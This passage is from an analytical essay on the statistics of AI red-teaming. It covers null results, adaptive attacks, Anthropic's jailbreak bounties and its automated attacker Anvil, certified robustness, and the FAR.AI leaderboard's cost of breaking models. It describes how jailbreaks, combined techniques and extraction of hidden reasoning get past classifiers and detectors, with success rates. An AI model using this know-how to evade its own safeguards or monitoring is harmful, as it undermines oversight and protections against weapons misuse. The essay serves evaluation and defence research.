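Every formula so far counts independent trials, and a test usually has fewer of those than prompts. Benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one version will tend to refuse the others. Survey statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size,

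$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of prompts in each group and $\rho$ is the correlation between results within a group. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts count for about 153, and the upper bound rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%. Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends a statistical model of the correlation for the bound itself.

The correction is much larger for augmentation search, where each request forms a group of hundreds or thousands of attempts. With 159 requests, 1,000 attempts at each, and the same correlation of 0.1, the 159,000 attempts count for about 1,576 independent ones. With 10,000 attempts per request, the figure rises only to 1,589. More attempts at the same requests provide hardly any information about other requests, so a tester who wants to learn about harmful requests in general has to add new ones.

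The tester also can't estimate $\rho$ from a null result, because the outcomes don't vary. They have to assume a value or take it from an earlier test in which some attempts succeeded.

Kaur uses Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 to show how unclear counting affects a published result. The card reports that the model's response was judged more harmful than a standard refusal for four of 328 prompts. If the prompts are the independent units, the 95% interval for the failure rate runs from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses, which users would want because responses are what they receive. If a prompt counted as a failure whenever at least one of its five responses was harmful, the rate per response could be anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2%. The card also notes that one of the four prompts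 disrupted the model in about half of its responses, which is the kind of correlation the formula corrects for.

Anthropic's *Claude 2* announcement reported that the model was "2x better at giving harmless responses" than Claude 1.3 in an internal red-teaming evaluation. Readers can't turn a ratio like this into a bound without the counts behind it.

For adaptive attacks, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, even if an expert sends 100 prompts, each based on the reply to the last. A second trial would need another operator, or an automated attacker with a new random seed, to start again without knowledge of the first. Counting each prompt as a trial would inflate the sample size a hundredfold, and Kaur thinks this is the most likely way evaluators would misuse the framework in their own favour.

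The total length of a red-teaming effort is therefore a poor measure of sample size. The 1,700 hours of testing on Anthropic's newer classifiers could amount to many independent trials or only a few, depending on how many people or teams worked independently. After five independent campaigns without a success, the 95% upper bound on the chance that a sixth would succeed is still 45%. Those five campaigns may still be better evidence than thousands of random prompts if controls show that such campaigns usually find flaws.

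### How much evidence is enough

Kaur takes the required strength of evidence from the costs of being wrong. Let $L$ be the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of delaying a safe one, and let $O_0$ be the odds, before the test, that the model is unsafe. Releasing it has the lower expected cost when the odds after the test are at most $1/L$. The test therefore has to multiply the odds by no more than

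$$\tau=\frac{1}{L\,O_0}$$

Suppose a regulator considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a delay and starts from even odds that the model is unsafe. Then $\tau$ is 1/100, so the test must reduce the odds a hundredfold. According to the last row of the table above, this takes 915 prompts for a rate of one in 100, 9,204 for one in 1,000 and 92,097 for one in 10,000. Three independent campaigns with the 90% and 10% success rates described earlier would also be enough, but Kaur chose those rates for illustration and did not measure them on a real procedure.

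The number of prompts required depends heavily on the starting odds. If the regulator begins with odds of one to nine that the model is unsafe, the number falls from 9,204 to about 4,800. With odds of one to 1,000, $\tau$ is 10, and the rule would approve release without any test. A developer who is confident enough in advance can therefore justify almost any reduction in testing, including doing none.

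Littlewood and Strigini insisted that strong prior beliefs must have a scientific basis. The statistics paper *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that pretending to know nothing isn't neutral, because different ways of representing ignorance can lead to conflicting advice. It recommends using all the available information openly, because "it is better to be candid than conservative". For an AI developer, that would mean publishing the starting odds and the reasons for them, so that others can repeat the calculation with their own.

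### The charge of security theatre

A harsher criticism is that red-teaming mainly serves to reassure people. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, reviewed 104 research papers and six public exercises of systems such as Bing Chat, GPT-4 and two versions of Claude. All six exercises found problematic behaviour, and none led to a decision not to release the model. Only half led to published examples of the harmful behaviour. The reviewers often couldn't tell whether the developers had adequately dealt with the problems.

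They concluded that presenting red-teaming as the answer to every concern about model safety "verges on security theater". But they accepted that companies may use red-teaming effectively in private, and found that in each of the six cases it revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They described current evaluations as "necessary but perhaps insufficient" tests of safety.

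That no model was held back is weak evidence for the charge, since a company that finds a flaw, repairs it and then releases the model has used the test well. The lack of information about repairs is more damaging. Feffer and colleagues warned that without this information, red-teaming could become an "approval-stamping process", in which a company cites the exercise itself as assurance that the model is safe. Their cases are also old for this field and predate the withdrawal of Fable 5, though that withdrawal required government export controls.

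Others have made milder versions of the criticism. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes red-teaming as a small part of the tools needed and criticizes it for concentrating too narrowly on technical flaws in models. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) acknowledges "a healthy dose of skepticism" about whether current efforts work and responds with case studies from the company's own testing.

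Kaur considers it an overcorrection to call safety benchmarks worthless. A test provides evidence about particular propositions, such as "this system fails on fewer than one in 174 requests of this kind", which its designers can identify beforehand. That is a good answer to the claim that null results are uninformative, but Feffer and colleagues mostly objected that outsiders couldn't see what the findings had changed. All six of their exercises found failures, so no calculation about null results would have changed them.

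The two papers largely agree on the remedy. Kaur wants developers to register the harms, the rates they hope to detect and their decision criteria before testing, and then to publish the number of trials and failures. In a preliminary review of nine developer documents from 2023 to 2025, Kaur found only one harm result with exact numbers for both trials and failures, and none with enough information about correlation to interpret the result. Feffer and colleagues drew up questions for red teams, including some to answer before the exercise begins, such as how much risk would be acceptable.

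## Attacks the search did not try

The bound from a null result covers only attacks like the ones in the test. Anyone who goes on to call the system robust assumes that attacks nobody tried would have failed too. Write $T$ for the attacks the tester tried and $A$ for everything an attacker might try, which includes $T$. Then

$$\max_{a\in T}\mathrm{ASR}(a)\le\max_{a\in A}\mathrm{ASR}(a)$$

The highest ASR in the test can be 0% even when an attacker with the best method would get 100%. To treat the two rates as roughly equal, a tester needs some reason to think that the tested attacks were about as good as any others. Augmentation search gives little reason by itself, because it doesn't use refusals to improve later attempts.

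### Image classifiers

Researchers first met this problem on a large scale with image classifiers, programs that label pictures. An attacker can make a classifier mistake one object for another by changing pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers designed many defences, typically tested them against the then-standard attacks, and reported that they worked.

In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. Seven had looked strong largely because they made the standard attacks malfunction. The researchers built attacks tailored to each of those seven, and defeated six completely and one partly.

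Designers then began to include adaptive attacks in their own tests, but this didn't help much. (In this literature, "adaptive" also describes an attack fitted to a particular defence, even if it doesn't learn from the target's responses.) Two years later, Florian Tramèr and three co-authors took 13 newer defences whose designers had all attempted adaptive attacks, and got past every one. They picked the 13 as instructive examples, so the result doesn't give a failure rate for defences in general. It does suggest that designers are poor judges of their own work. When a designer fails to break their own defence, the defence may be good, or the designer may not have thought of the right attack.

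### Twelve defences for language models

According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), most people who designed defences for language models went back to testing them with fixed attacks. They reused jailbreaks that had worked on earlier models, or ran a general-purpose attack program without fitting it to the defence. The researchers, some of whom worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 of these defences with the methods they thought most likely to work against each. They used several kinds of automated search and an online contest with more than 500 participants.

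Most of the 12 defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two defences that add instructions to the prompt had let through as few as 1% of the attacks in a standard fixed set, but they let through over 95% of the adaptive ones. For a model trained to resist hidden instructions, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Of the four defences that were separate detectors, three, including Google's commercial Model Armor, failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71% of the time.

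One of the 12 defenses was circuit breaking, a training method against which Best-of-N had a 52% success rate. An attacker model that learned from its own results had a 100% success rate on requests from the same benchmark. The two studies judged answers differently, so these rates are not precisely comparable. Still, a tester using only random augmentations would have recorded about half of the requests as unbroken.

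Another defence relied on a check that was meant to stay hidden from attackers. Secrecy helped a little, since the automated search beat the defence 76% of the time without information about the check and 95% of the time once the researchers supplied the details.

The tests behind these numbers were in some ways harder on the defences than real attacks would be. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, since they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how hard it would be to break. When they attacked detectors, their program saw the detector's confidence score after each attempt, which a customer rarely would. They also attacked each defence in isolation, while a company can combine several and watch for suspicious accounts. They accept that detectors are useful against casual attackers. But these caveats don't justify the original near-zero figures,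 which readers would naturally have taken as evidence of robustness.

They say a good evaluation should "try as hard as possible to break the defense and ultimately fail". By that standard, two null results from the same number of attempts can differ greatly in value, depending on how good the attempts were.

People were better than programs at attacking language models. The reverse was true of image classifiers, where simple algorithms that needed little compute had outdone any human. On a selected subset of the language-model tests, automated search succeeded in 69% of cases and the human contestants in all of them. This comparison somewhat overstates the humans' advantage, because the researchers counted a case as a success if any one of hundreds of people succeeded.

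### Three thousand hours without a universal jailbreak

If people are the better attackers, a long campaign by skilled people should be much stronger evidence than a fixed list. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes such a campaign against a prototype of the company's first-generation classifiers. Anthropic gave outside testers ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that would get detailed answers to all ten. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking the prototype, and none of them found such a jailbreak.

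In February 2025, Anthropic put a guarded model online for a week and invited anyone to try to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged one of the four jailbreaks to be universal and another to be borderline, and paid the four participants a total of $55,000. The 339 people who passed at least one question together spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge.

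The earlier result concerned a different version of the system, so it was not wrong. The prototype had refused too many harmless questions to be practical, and Anthropic had reworked it. Even without that change, a failure would have been unsurprising. Someone with no prior knowledge who saw 3,000 hours pass without a failure should put the probability of one in the next 3,700 hours at $3{,}700/6{,}700$, or 55%. That calculation treats every hour as equally dangerous, but in a human campaign the later hours are probably more dangerous, because attackers build on what they have learned. All four successes came in the last two days, which is consistent with this.

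The challenge was easier than a real attack. An automated grader told participants immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal operation, it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered them and updated the classifiers when it found a weakness. So the challenge showed that a universal jailbreak existed, but not that a criminal would have found and used it.

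Government testers found another attack that the search did not try. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that red-teamers from two government bodies, one American and one British, developed a universal jailbreak that evaded the company's standard detection methods. Anthropic decided that patching that one attack would not be enough.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* presented the successor system in January 2026. It uses a fortieth as much computation as the classifier it was compared with and refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Red-teamers found no universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours, which is the same kind of null result as the prototype's, but from fewer hours. Later that year, in tests by Zhu and colleagues, Boundary Point Jailbreaking nearly always got past a classifier on Anthropic's products.

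### Anvil against the bounty hunters

In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bounty programme combined. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* explains that the company might one day face attackers more sophisticated than any it could simulate with bounties. Anthropic recorded the goal as complete on October 6 and described the resulting system, Anvil, on its Safeguards blog in mid-November.

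Anvil runs many independent Claude sessions at once. Each session sends requests to the target, reads the responses and adjusts its approach. Researchers can also give each session ideas to start from. The Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi (智东西) reported the results in detail in *Anthropic新AI红客来了* (2026).

In one bounty on the classifiers that guard against biological misuse, people spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks. They found a high-severity jailbreak for one of eight questions and weaker ones for three others. Anthropic then ran Anvil on the same eight questions with three generations of the classifier. Anvil found a more severe jailbreak than the best human submission in 23 of the 24 question-classifier pairs and tied in the other. Anvil took 24 to 48 hours.

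The 430 hours had produced nothing for half of the questions, so someone could have wrongly concluded that the classifier was robust on those topics.

The gap between 48 hours and 430 is smaller than it sounds, because Anvil's figure is elapsed time with many sessions working in parallel, while the human figure adds up the hours of everyone involved. Anvil also found more severe jailbreaks for the same number of requests, but it has tools for probing the classifier's scores, which bounty hunters may not have had. Anthropic set the goal, built the attacker and judged the outcome. It has an obvious interest in announcing that it met the goal, but this success also reflects badly on its own classifiers, so the bias could run either way.

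Anvil did well in two other areas. One was cybersecurity, where the target had to carry out a complete attack in a simulated environment. Two outside expert teams had tested Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 for over 225 hours and 42,000 requests without finding a universal jailbreak. Outside experts attempted 22 of 24 task-model pairs and reported 11 successes. Anthropic disallowed nine because the experts had used a second model, with weaker safeguards or none, to write or run attack code. Anvil succeeded on all 24, and its first successes took between half an hour and three and a half hours.

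Disallowing the nine makes sense for measuring how well one model's safeguards work, but less sense for predicting real attacks, since an attacker would willingly use a second model.

Anthropic also compared Anvil with its previous best automated system, at a similar budget, on 124 cybersecurity tasks. The older system succeeded on 75 and Anvil on 118, so Anvil must have succeeded on at least 43 of the 49 tasks the older system failed. At least 88% of the older system's failures therefore occurred because the attacker was too weak, and a developer who had only that system could not have known this.

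The last area was a safeguard meant to stop users from extracting the private reasoning a model produces before it answers. Human experts needed about 102,200 requests to get their first substantial leak, and Anvil needed 435. If the experts had stopped at 100,000, the rule of three would have put the success rate below 0.003%, and the safeguard would have looked excellent. That calculation treats each request as an independent trial, which Kaur warns against for adaptive attacks. The worst leaks that the experts and Anvil eventually found were about equally severe.

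Results like these go out of date because Anvil generally succeeds more often when it runs on a stronger Claude model. A safeguard that withstands it this year may not withstand next year's version. Outsiders can't easily use Claude this way. When Anthropic turned on the attacking model's safeguards, they blocked 97% of the red-teaming sessions, most of them at the first request, so an outsider would need a capable model without such safeguards. On the classifiers for chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* concedes that "we cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

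### What each side missed

Anvil found more serious jailbreaks than people did, but from a narrower range of strategies. Anthropic sampled both sides' attack records from the biology tests and had Claude sort the strategies into 54 groups. Both sides had found 30 of the groups, only the humans had found 18, and only Anvil had found 6. Testing with Anvil alone would therefore have missed a third of the groups.

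The strategies Anvil did not try were mostly weaker, with a median score of 0.38 for the groups only humans used and 0.65 for those only Anvil used. But some of that difference may come from how well the strategies were carried out. Anvil had the higher average score on 21 of the 30 groups that both used, so it might also score higher with the human-only strategies than their inventors did.

Ecologists use overlaps like this to estimate how many animals they haven't seen. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and check how many of the next catch have marks. If two searches are independent and every strategy is equally easy to find, the total number of groups is roughly

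$$\frac{48\times 36}{30}\approx 58$$

which would leave about four that neither side had found. (This is an illustration; Anthropic did not make the calculation.) The real number is probably higher. Some strategies are more obvious than others, so both sides tend to find the same ones, and this makes the overlap larger and the estimate smaller. Researchers can also give Anvil ideas that people have already had. And sorting attacks into existing groups hides new variants that happen to resemble old ones.

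Even a good estimate of the number of missing groups would not say how dangerous they are. An attacker needs only one that works.

Nasr and colleagues found in 2025 that people did much better than automated search, but a year later Anvil did better than people. The trend is clear enough, although the targets and rules differed too much for a precise comparison. The 18 human-only groups are the best reason to keep paying human testers.

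### Replayed attacks, adaptive attacks and live traffic

All these tests are meant to predict what real attackers will manage. Anthropic could partly check such predictions for the safeguard on private reasoning, because it measured successive versions in three ways. It replayed a fixed set of attacks. It let Anvil adapt to each version and counted the requests Anvil needed to get substantial leaks in half of its sessions. It also tracked how often extraction succeeded in live traffic (the requests customers sent). The table gives the figures that Zhidongxi reported.

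| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed attacks that got through | 31.5% | 0.4% |
| Requests Anvil needed, Opus 5.5 | 2,631 | 9,003 |
| Requests Anvil needed, Fable 5.1 | 1,254 | 3,764 |
| Extraction success in live traffic, Opus 5 | 18.6% | 8.1% |
| Extraction success in live traffic, Fable 5.1 | 33.8% | 0% |

Every measure improved, but by very different amounts. The success rate of replayed attacks fell by a factor of almost 80, while Anvil needed only about three times as many requests as before. Someone who saw only the first row would have thought the problem nearly solved. A fixed attack can't adapt when the developer blocks it, and developers who know which attacks are in the set will tend to fix exactly those.

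*Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing* (Skye and Eam, 2026), a small experiment inspired by Anvil, reports an equally impressive score on a fixed test. An AI agent retrained a small model whose refusals had been removed. On questions the agent had not used during development, graders marked one of 663 judgments as harmful assistance, compared with 26 for the official version of the model. But those questions came from the same two benchmarks as the ones the agent had practised on, so the score is weak evidence of how the model would do against someone trying to break it. The paper recommends tests on unfamiliar kinds of scenario.

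Anvil's tests of this safeguard were not fully adaptive either. To save time, Anthropic started the sessions from a library of 79 pairs of a task and a strategy that had already worked. This cut an evaluation from about a day to three hours and still ranked the versions in the same order. The threefold increase therefore applies to known strategies, and an attacker with a new strategy might find the upgraded safeguard no harder to beat than the old one.

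The effect of a threefold increase on real attacks depends on the mix of casual and persistent attackers. Suppose, for simplicity, that every request has the same chance of success and the new safeguard cuts that chance to a third. An attacker whose budget used to give them a 10% chance now has about 3.5%. One whose budget used to give them a 99% chance still has 78%. The safeguard would therefore prevent most casual extraction but leave determined attackers mostly successful.

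The live figures are consistent with this but can't confirm it. Attack success on Fable 5.1 fell to zero, as the replayed attacks would have suggested, but on Opus 5 it fell by only a little more than half. Fable 5.1 is the only model in both the Anvil rows and the live rows. Anthropic also introduced other protections during the same period, and it doesn't credit the whole decline to its work with Anvil. It reports that improvements in the Anvil tests coincided with lower attack success in live traffic, which is encouraging but weak evidence with so few models.

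The success rate of attacks in live traffic can't settle how well a safeguard works, even though the attackers are real, because the mix of attackers changes too. If unskilled users give up after the first block and skilled ones carry on, the success rate could rise even though the safeguard has improved. A rate of 0% might mean that the safeguard works, but it might equally mean that the people who could have succeeded had moved to another model.

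A company also has to recognise misuse to count it. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer monitoring method in which Claude assesses each conversation right after responding. Since June 2026 it has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified, so earlier counts of misuse must have been too low. On Fable 5 the method flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labels potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, but nobody knows how many harmful conversations both miss.

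The adaptive test is the safest of the three for predicting real use before release, because it is the least likely to make a weak safeguard look finished. Live data can correct the prediction after release, at least for attackers the company can detect.

### Proofs for a defined set of changes

The one way to draw conclusions about attacks that nobody has tried is to prove them, an approach called certified robustness. The best-known method, randomized smoothing, comes from work on image classifiers. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), by Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter, gave it a rigorous basis.

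Like augmentation search, it relies on random changes, but here the defender makes them. The defender takes a picture, makes many copies, adds random noise to each, and has the classifier label all of them. The most common label becomes the final answer. Suppose a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies would get that label, and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$. An attacker now alters the original picture by an amount $r$, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Cohen and his co-authors proved that the share voting for the same label is still at least

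$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The label can't change while this share is above one half, which gives a safe radius of

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.99$, $R$ is about 1.16. No alteration smaller than that can change the answer, whatever method the attacker uses. The defender has to estimate $p$ from a sample, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong, but the defender can set that chance in advance.

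The theorem limits how quickly the vote can shift as the picture changes, so testing a random sample of changes gives some information about the worst possible change. A null result from augmentation search has no such theorem behind it, so a model that refuses 10,000 random misspellings of a request can still accept the next one.

The guarantee is narrow, however. If each colour value runs from 0 to 1, turning a single black pixel white is a change of $\sqrt{3}$, or 1.73, which is outside the radius of 1.16. The classifier would probably still label the picture correctly, but the certificate doesn't guarantee it. The certificate also doesn't cover rotating the picture slightly, which changes many pixels at once. On ImageNet, a large standard collection of photographs, the method could certify correct answers for 49% of pictures against changes of up to 0.5.

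*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Aounon Kumar, Chirag Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) proposes a similar kind of certification for language models, covering attacks that add text to the end of a harmful request. A filter checks the full prompt, then the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to $d$ tokens. If it flags any of these versions, the system refuses. When an attacker has added no more than $d$ tokens, one of the versions is the original request, so the attack works only if the filter would have missed that request anyway.

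The drawback is more false alarms, since every harmless prompt now goes through $d+1$ checks. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts and its errors are independent, allowing for 20 removable tokens raises the rate to $1-0.99^{21}$, or about 19%. The true increase would be smaller because the shortened prompts resemble one another.

A developer could in principle certify a system against some of the changes that augmentation search makes, such as altering up to five letters, because those changes are easy to define. The certificate wouldn't apply if an attacker reworded the request. A proof needs a definition of what it covers, and the set of all the ways to ask for the same thing is much harder to define.

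## Comparing models by the cost of breaking them

A buyer or regulator who can't get a proof of safety can still ask which of two models is harder to break. Comparing their published attack success rates may not show this, because the two rates often measure different things.

### When two success rates can be compared

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) draw an analogy to medical trials, where a new treatment isn't shown to be better because more patients survived two years on it than survived three years on the old one. They treat an attack success rate (ASR) as an estimate of an underlying probability, and consider a comparison of ASRs sound if it meets two conditions. The underlying probabilities must be worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and each ASR must accurately estimate its own probability (measurement validity). To define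 the probability, a tester must specify what counts as success, which harmful requests an attacker might make, and what access and resources the attacker has.

Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of incoherence is a study by Huang and colleagues, who reported success rates of 89% for their new attack and 31% for an older one on the same model. The new attack drew 392 responses to each request and kept the most promising one, while the older attack drew only one. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts, so much of the gap could come from the extra attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, with the sampling randomness turned up, and 83% succeeded. Another study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaks on that model, though with a different judge.

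Changing the number of attempts per request can also reverse a ranking of models. Suppose a tester has 100 harmful requests. Model A has a 50% chance per attempt of answering each of ten requests and never answers the other 90. Model B has a 2% chance per attempt of answering each of the 100.

| Attempts per request | Model A's ASR | Model B's ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2% |
| 5 | 9.7% | 9.6% |
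| 10 | 10% | 18% |
| 100 | 10% | 87% |

With one attempt, B looks more than twice as robust. After five they are level, and after 100 B has answered nearly everything while A is still at 10%. B is the better choice if the main concern is many people who each ask once, and A is better against someone who keeps trying. Ranking models at only one number of attempts means choosing between these attackers, whether or not the ranking's designers intended to.

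A comparison of ASRs can be invalid because some of the requests are not clearly harmful. One set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts included a question about how to use dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the set's ten prompts on political activities. A model that answers such questions gets a higher ASR without being any more dangerous.

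The judge can also make equally robust models look different. If a judge catches a share $t$ of the real successes and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the failures, a model whose true success rate is $\alpha$ will on average score

$$t\alpha+f(1-\alpha)$$

Suppose attacks succeed 50% of the time against each of two models, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. On the first model it catches 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures, so the measured rate is 46%. On the second it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. Using the same judge for both models therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. In practice, researchers found that their judges often mistook one kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful answer, but rarely made that mistake with other models. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately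 for each model.

Safeguard settings matter at least as much. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests on several variants of one model. On requests for help with evading screening, an early variant without the external biology classifiers rarely refused, while every variant with the full production safeguards refused. OpenAI then supplied a new variant that refused every request even without the classifiers. The same model could have ranked near the top or the bottom, depending on which variant was tested.

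Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that deliberately tests models in different configurations. It tests proprietary models through their developers' own services and open-weight models on local machines without safety classifiers, because that is how a motivated attacker would use them. This is sensible for predicting misuse, but a low score for an open-weight model doesn't show that its refusal training is worse, since the proprietary models may have had classifiers. The index also gives credit for answering harmless requests, so it doesn't measure robustness alone.

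### Measuring effort

Counting attempts gives every attempt equal weight, however much computation it uses. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) borrow the work factor from computer security, which is the amount of computation an attacker needs to break a system. They add up the arithmetic operations used by the target, the judge and any attacker model, then find the average per request, in teraFLOPs (trillions of operations), by the time half the requests have succeeded.

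One study tested three kinds of attack on ten small open-weight models, with up to ten queries per request. On one version of Tulu 3, an attacker model eventually succeeded on 75% of the requests, and a set of fixed templates succeeded on 67%. But the templates reached the halfway mark after 41 teraFLOPs, while the attacker model needed 80, so an attacker with limited compute would prefer the templates despite their lower final success rate.

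Cost doesn't remove the dependence on the attack, however. The table compares Qwen3-4B with a version that had extra safety training.

| Attack | Cost to break half the requests, Qwen3-4B | With extra safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | 21 teraFLOPs | 25 teraFLOPs |
| Attacker model | 31 teraFLOPs | 45 teraFLOPs |
| Gradient-based search | never reached half | 189 teraFLOPs |

The extra training made the model harder to break with two of the attacks and much easier with the third. Anyone who had run only one attack would have been confident in a ranking that might have been wrong.

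Computation is also an awkward measure for comparing models of different sizes. Gradient-based search needed 20 times as much computation on a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters as on one with 0.5 billion, but each query to the larger model takes about 14 times as much, so most of its apparent robustness may just be due to its size. An attacker using a hosted model pays the developer's price per token, which may not closely track the computation used.

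The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, has measured expert time instead. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), its testers took about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one model and about 7 hours for another released six months later. They eventually broke every system they tested. Skilled people are scarcer than computation, so expert time is probably a better indicator of who could carry out an attack. But a 42-fold rise between two models doesn't establish a trend, and the hours depend on who the experts are and what tools they have. Automated attackers such as Anthropic's Anvil could also break a safeguard with little computation even if it still takes a person all day.

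### FAR.AI's leaderboard

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, is the most thorough public attempt to estimate the cost of breaking leading models. The researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, adapting most from papers, code repositories and online forums and devising a few themselves. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer assembled another 500 by hand.

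This is a close relative of augmentation search, but the ingredients are known jailbreak techniques instead of surface changes to spelling or lettering.

The attacks had 360 goals, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technical requests that two outside experts each reviewed, and half were plainer requests with obvious harmful intent. Running every combination on every goal would have been too expensive, so the researchers tested them in three stages. A combination first had to succeed on at least four of eight goals in an area, then on at least half of 24 new ones. The researchers ran those that passed both stages on all 72 goals in the area, and called a combination universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of them.

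They tested the models through the developers' own interfaces in June and July 2026. The table gives the number of combinations that were universal in at least one area.

| Model | Random (of 1,000) | Hand-built (of 500) | Spending per jailbreak found | Estimated cost of finding the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102 to $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307 to $581 |
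| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found | over $14,200 |

The first cost column is the money spent on random search divided by the number of jailbreaks found. The second is an estimate of what an attacker who needs only one jailbreak would expect to spend. Its ranges cover the four areas in which Grok and Gemini broke. Random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on either model.

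FAR.AI's launch announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says that Grok and Gemini "each broke for under $300", which is true only of the first measure. It also says that $58 bought an attack on Grok that worked in every area tested. The technical report contradicts this. A jailbreak counted if it was universal in just one area, and none was universal in biology. The order of the areas also depends on the measure. Cyber was Grok's cheapest area at $24 per jailbreak found, but the most expensive of the four by the estimated cost of finding the first jailbreak, at $206. This may be because the second measure discounts jailbreaks that are minor variations on one another.

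### Where the $14,200 comes from

The estimate imagines an attacker who picks combinations at random and tries each on eight requests. If at least half succeed, the attacker extends the test to 103 requests, enough to be fairly sure that the combination is universal, and stops at the first one that passes. The expected cost is roughly

$$c\times m\times\frac{V}{W}\times r$$

where $c$ is the price of one attempt, $m$ the average number of attempts per combination, $V$ the number of combinations in the pool, $W$ the number expected to pass both tests, and $r$ a correction for near-duplicates.

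When no combination in the pool works, $W$ is zero and the cost becomes infinite. Timm and colleagues then apply the rule of three, which limits $W$ to about 3 of the 1,000 random combinations at 95% confidence. At that limit, an attacker would have to test at least 334 combinations on average. Multiplying that number by the cost of each test gives a lower bound on the total cost.

The printed figure doesn't quite fit this formula. It is $14,200 for every model and area without a universal jailbreak, although the models' prices differ. It is also $14,200 for a second hypothetical attacker, who skips the quick screen and tries every combination on 103 requests. Under the formula, the attacker who screens should pay far less, because nearly all combinations would drop out after eight attempts.

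The $14,200 looks like the bound for the wasteful attacker. Spread over 334 combinations, it is about $42.50 each, which is 41 cents per attempt with 103 attempts and $5.30 with eight. The whole random search on Grok cost about $3,650 for at least 40,000 attempts, or 9 cents each. Fable 5 may well cost more per attempt than Grok, but $5.30 for a single exchange is hard to believe. If the $14,200 is for the wasteful attacker, the bound for an attacker who screens first would be nearer $1,100, which is 5 to 11 times the estimate for Grok and 2 to 4 times that for Gemini. FAR.AI's headline of a gap of more than a hundredfold would then be unproven, though the true gap could still be that large or larger.

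The bound is also an average, so an attacker could succeed with less effort. If one combination in 334 works, an attacker has about a 10% chance of finding one in the first 35 tries. The estimate also doesn't include the work of building FAR.AI's toolkit, which an attacker starting from scratch would have to do.

### How much the ranking supports

The models rank in the same order without any dollar figures. On the random combinations, Grok's rate was 6.3% and Gemini's was 1.8%, while the 95% upper bound for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol was 0.3%. The test conditions differed slightly, but the differences don't explain the result. FAR.AI ran the first stage with less reasoning on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which normally makes a model easier to jailbreak. The security company F5 (2026) also put Fable 5 at the top of its own index and Grok 4.5 at the bottom when it added them that summer.

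Some evidence suggests that the ranking extends beyond random combinations. Across the ten pairings of an area with Grok or Gemini, the success rates of the random and hand-built combinations had a rank correlation of 0.93, so both methods found largely the same weak points. But both used the same 67 techniques, so the comparison doesn't show how the models would rank against other techniques.

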